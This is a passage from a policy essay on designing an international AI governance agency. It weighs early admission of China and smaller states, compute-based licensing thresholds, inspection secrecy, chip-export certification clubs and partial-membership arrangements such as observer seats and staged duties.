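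Excluding a state has a drawback today that it did not have in 1980, because the state can now join another institution. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) describe WAICO as a case of competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of the old ones. Just before WAICO was founded, they scored 15 AI bodies and documents. Each gained up to one point apiece for emphasizing sovereignty, development and openness, and lost up to one point apiece for emphasizing rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the Council of Europe's AI convention scored −1.5.

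The index exaggerates the contrast, because a body that gave full weight to all five would still score +1, and WAICO's stated principles include safety. But it is plausible that bodies that screen members for shared values put more emphasis on rights and safety, while those open to everybody leave more room for sovereignty and development. A state that the founders keep waiting may therefore learn different norms elsewhere in the meantime.

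This is a good argument for admitting governments that have not yet taken sides. Brazil and Indonesia were among WAICO's founders, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Brazil also adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. In August 2026 Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they cannot belong to both camps, according to ChinaTechNews.com. If sent, the letter would cut off some of the contact that early admission relies on. The argument is much weaker for China, which would bring WAICO's outlook into the agency.

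### Sixteen years is a long time

China signed the nuclear test ban sixteen years after it joined the disarmament conference in Geneva. States that join an AI agency will probably have less time to change. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow between 11 and 64 times in two years, the time China took after joining the conference to set up a division of five officials. Nobody knows whether the rate will last, but if an agency's members changed as slowly as China did, it could easily be too late to influence the decisions it was founded to shape.

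Some steps have come faster in AI than they did in arms control. China's industry alliance, for example, produced its own version of the Seoul commitments within seven months. But in arms control, too, states adopted the language and set up new offices early, and only later accepted limits that required sacrifice, so a quick written promise is weak evidence of how soon a government would stop a dangerous project.

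How much a delay matters depends on the kind of harm. The World Internet Conference separates harms that are already occurring, such as AI-assisted crime and failures in critical systems, from catastrophic ones, such as losing control of a highly autonomous system. A country that cracks down on AI fraud in 2035 can still prevent fraud in 2036, but a country that changes its policy after an irreversible harm has acted too late.

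A better argument for hurrying doesn't depend on socialization. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will lead. The United States and China could each promise that, if it were first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. Before then, most governments would much prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. The two are equal on average, but the guaranteed fifth includes their own survival.

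That promise would have to bind the winner when the winner was strongest. An agency that had inspected both countries for years might make it harder to prepare to cheat in secret, but it could hardly compel a country that already had superintelligence. The argument therefore favors bringing in the two leading powers early, provided the agency has real inspections from the start.

### Keeping standards and secrets

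In the pollution example, the founders could partly protect their rules from reluctant voters by fixing a strict limit before admitting them. This works less well for AI because the rules go out of date quickly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested licensing any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A year later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10²⁶, a hundred times as many, as the emerging threshold. If the agency worked by consensus, a laggard could weaken its rules by blocking revisions.

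The founders could limit this danger by reserving power for certain states. The International Atomic Energy Agency guarantees board seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues consider something similar for AI. Such a rule would prevent a majority of states without frontier developers from rewriting the standards, but it would not stop a powerful laggard, because it rewards capability regardless of safeguards.

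Inspections could also expose companies' training methods, because an agency needs to know how efficient the best methods are to set a sensible threshold. If a company found a way to train models ten times more efficiently, an inspector could pass the method to a rival country. States are thought to have used the nuclear agency to acquire technology in this way. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that each government inspect its own companies and that the agency certify the governments.

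That protects secrets, but it also means trusting a laggard's regulators, whose weakness may be why it is a laggard. The agency could avoid some of this problem by focusing on tests that reveal little, such as whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack. For tests that reveal more, it could adopt the nuclear agency's rules for handling intelligence, which restrict sensitive files to a few staff and punish leaks. Trager and colleagues expect that governments would still withhold some information.

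### States with little AI

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so their officials' views on restraint have little effect on how anyone builds them. These countries still matter to an agency. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so people in almost any country could misuse a stolen or openly released model. A small state may also host a foreign company's data center, and in many organizations its vote counts as much as America's.

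Persuasion should work better with AI laggards than with Beijing or Washington. Many of these governments are writing their first AI policies, and their officials have few settled views and no national champion to protect. But lack of staff is often a bigger obstacle than lack of will. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the agency would inspect companies for any government that asked, and the government would impose the penalties. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) adds that helping countries meet standards could give them access to advanced AI that exporters might otherwise refuse them.

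Aviation offers a precedent. After the UN's civil aviation organization audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, it sent its own staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to give training there, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. Kyrgyz officials presumably wanted safe airlines already and needed to know how to supervise them, so the training could work without changing their goals.

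Admitting small states early is a good policy even if it changes nobody's preferences, because China offers them training and WAICO has no safety test. The risk is that there are many small states, and they might outvote members who put safety first. Governments at the UN ranked help with skills and infrastructure above safety. An agency could give small states full access to its training but a limited share of the votes on frontier models. They would object, correctly, that the rules affect them too, so the board would need some seats for them.

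### Clubs and inclusive agencies

Most published proposals for an AI agency rely on incentives, not on changing what governments want. Under the certification plan by Trager and colleagues, members would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. To be certified, a state would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law. Penalties would then follow automatically, and a government that wanted to exempt a friendly state would have to get the rules changed. The plan draws on civil aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's government fails to meet international safety standards. A few states could start the scheme and admit others later, much as Downs and colleagues recommend.

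The plan assumed that the leading AI states would soon license developers or do something similar, but the United States does not. Applying the club's entry test would exclude the country with most of the world's AI computing power, and the club would lose much of the market that makes its penalties a deterrent. If the club waived the test for the United States, it would follow the pattern Davis found in economic organizations, which admit allies on easier terms. Trade controls are also difficult to apply to software, as the plan acknowledges, and they would do little to stop downloads of open-weight models.

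Belfield proposes admitting nearly every state to an International AI Agency, which would share the benefits of AI, set safeguards and check compliance. A separate agreement would forbid the export of the most advanced chips to states without a certified system of regulation. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to the agency. Belfield's design would let a laggard attend, learn and receive help while still giving it a material reason to reform.

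The scheme works only while a few companies control the supply of chips and frontier training needs enormous numbers of them. Belfield says the scheme would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced that need. China may also regard the scheme as American export controls under a new name. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and leave less room for cooperation.

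That report proposes a system centered on the UN and open to all countries. It argues that legitimacy calls for representing everyone, because AI's risks cross borders, and that poorer countries need access to the technology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-leads the program behind the report, also co-wrote the certification plan, so the two approaches have some common ground. Universal representation would make an agency's rules easier to defend, but it would not by itself give laggards a reason to obey them.

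*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a governing council with the United States and China as its first members. The council could later add other states with power over AI development. This amounts to admitting the two most capable laggards early, with each keeping its own means of checking on the other instead of relying on trust. The plan depends on both governments fearing superintelligence enough to stop, regardless of who is ahead. If either doubts the danger, it would have little other reason to stay in the agreement.

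Socialization plays a larger part in the argument, reported by Garfinkel and Heim, that China would accept rules more readily if it helped write them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* expects shared standards to create normative pressure, which is closer to social influence. Neither work predicts how long this would take or how burdensome a rule governments would accept as a result.

### Between a full seat and a closed door

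An agency doesn't have to choose between giving a laggard every right of membership and keeping it out. It could combine several partial arrangements.

| Design | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Observer seat | Officials can meet before their governments trust each other | The observer owes the agency nothing |
| Membership without a vote | The state accepts the rules and cannot loosen them | A powerful state will probably refuse |
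| Staged duties with dates | A willing state gets time to build a regulator | Somebody has to act when a date passes |
| Restricted access | Rivals learn fewer technical secrets | Officials must accept some rules without seeing the reasons |
| Suspension | Members can respond to misconduct after entry | Friends may protect the offender, or it may threaten to leave |

Britain tried something like observer status at Bletchley. Chinese officials attended on both days, but the organizers did not invite them to a public meeting on safety and security risks, according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had objected to inviting China at all, arguing that no reasonable person expected it to keep to what the summit agreed. This is a serious objection to relying on China's signature, but it gives little reason to stop Chinese officials from listening.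 Some participants in Garfinkel and Heim's workshop worried that people would speak less freely with Chinese representatives in the room. Smaller side meetings can address this, but if all the serious discussion moves there, the observers will miss the conversations most likely to change their minds.

The OECD lets countries adopt its AI recommendation without joining the organization. The recommendation had 47 adherents in 2024, nine of them non-members, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Non-members are willing to adopt it because it is not legally binding. An agency with binding rules could probably get small states to join without voting rights if it offered training and chips in return, but China and the United States would be very unlikely to let others write rules for their laboratories.

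Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks for the AI summits. The first would deal with advanced AI and admit countries based on criteria such as their AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, experts and regulations. Its members would review these criteria periodically. The second, on using AI in the public interest, would be open to many more countries. This split would keep the core group small, which helps persuasion. But the criteria mostly measure power. A country with leading laboratories and no binding safety rules could join the first track and help choose the hosts and set the agenda, while a careful country without such laboratories was limited to the second.

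Staged duties suit a government that is willing but unprepared. The agency could begin with incident reporting, which the World Internet Conference lists among the clearest gaps, then check that companies had published the safety policies they promised, and later monitor data centers. Russia kept its seat in the Council of Europe even as it missed its deadlines, so each stage should bring something the state wants, such as a vote or permission to import more chips. A government that missed a deadline would not get the benefit, and the other members would not need to agree on a punishment. The founders would have to accept deadlines too, and the EU's postponement shows that founders also miss them.

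Restricting sensitive material protects companies but makes persuasion harder. Trager and colleagues suggest that an agency could adopt a standard on one government's recommendation without hearing the technical reasons, though they concede that this may do less to motivate change. Johnston's account of persuasion supports this concern, since an official who never sees the argument can only defer to its source. Chinese and American officials are unlikely to defer to each other's regulators on such a matter. But the agency could keep the details of training methods secret while publishing evidence of what a dangerous model did in tests.

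Suspension is the only one of these designs that deals with a member whose conduct worsens after it joins. Davis finds that exit and expulsion are rare, and that members can't expect much leverage to reform a state that joined mainly for status. Agreeing on the suspension rule in advance would help, because the offender's friends would have to change it openly to protect the offender. The agency should be able to suspend a member's votes, chip imports and technical help while inspections continue. If it expelled the United States or China, its inspectors would lose access to the laboratories they most needed to see.
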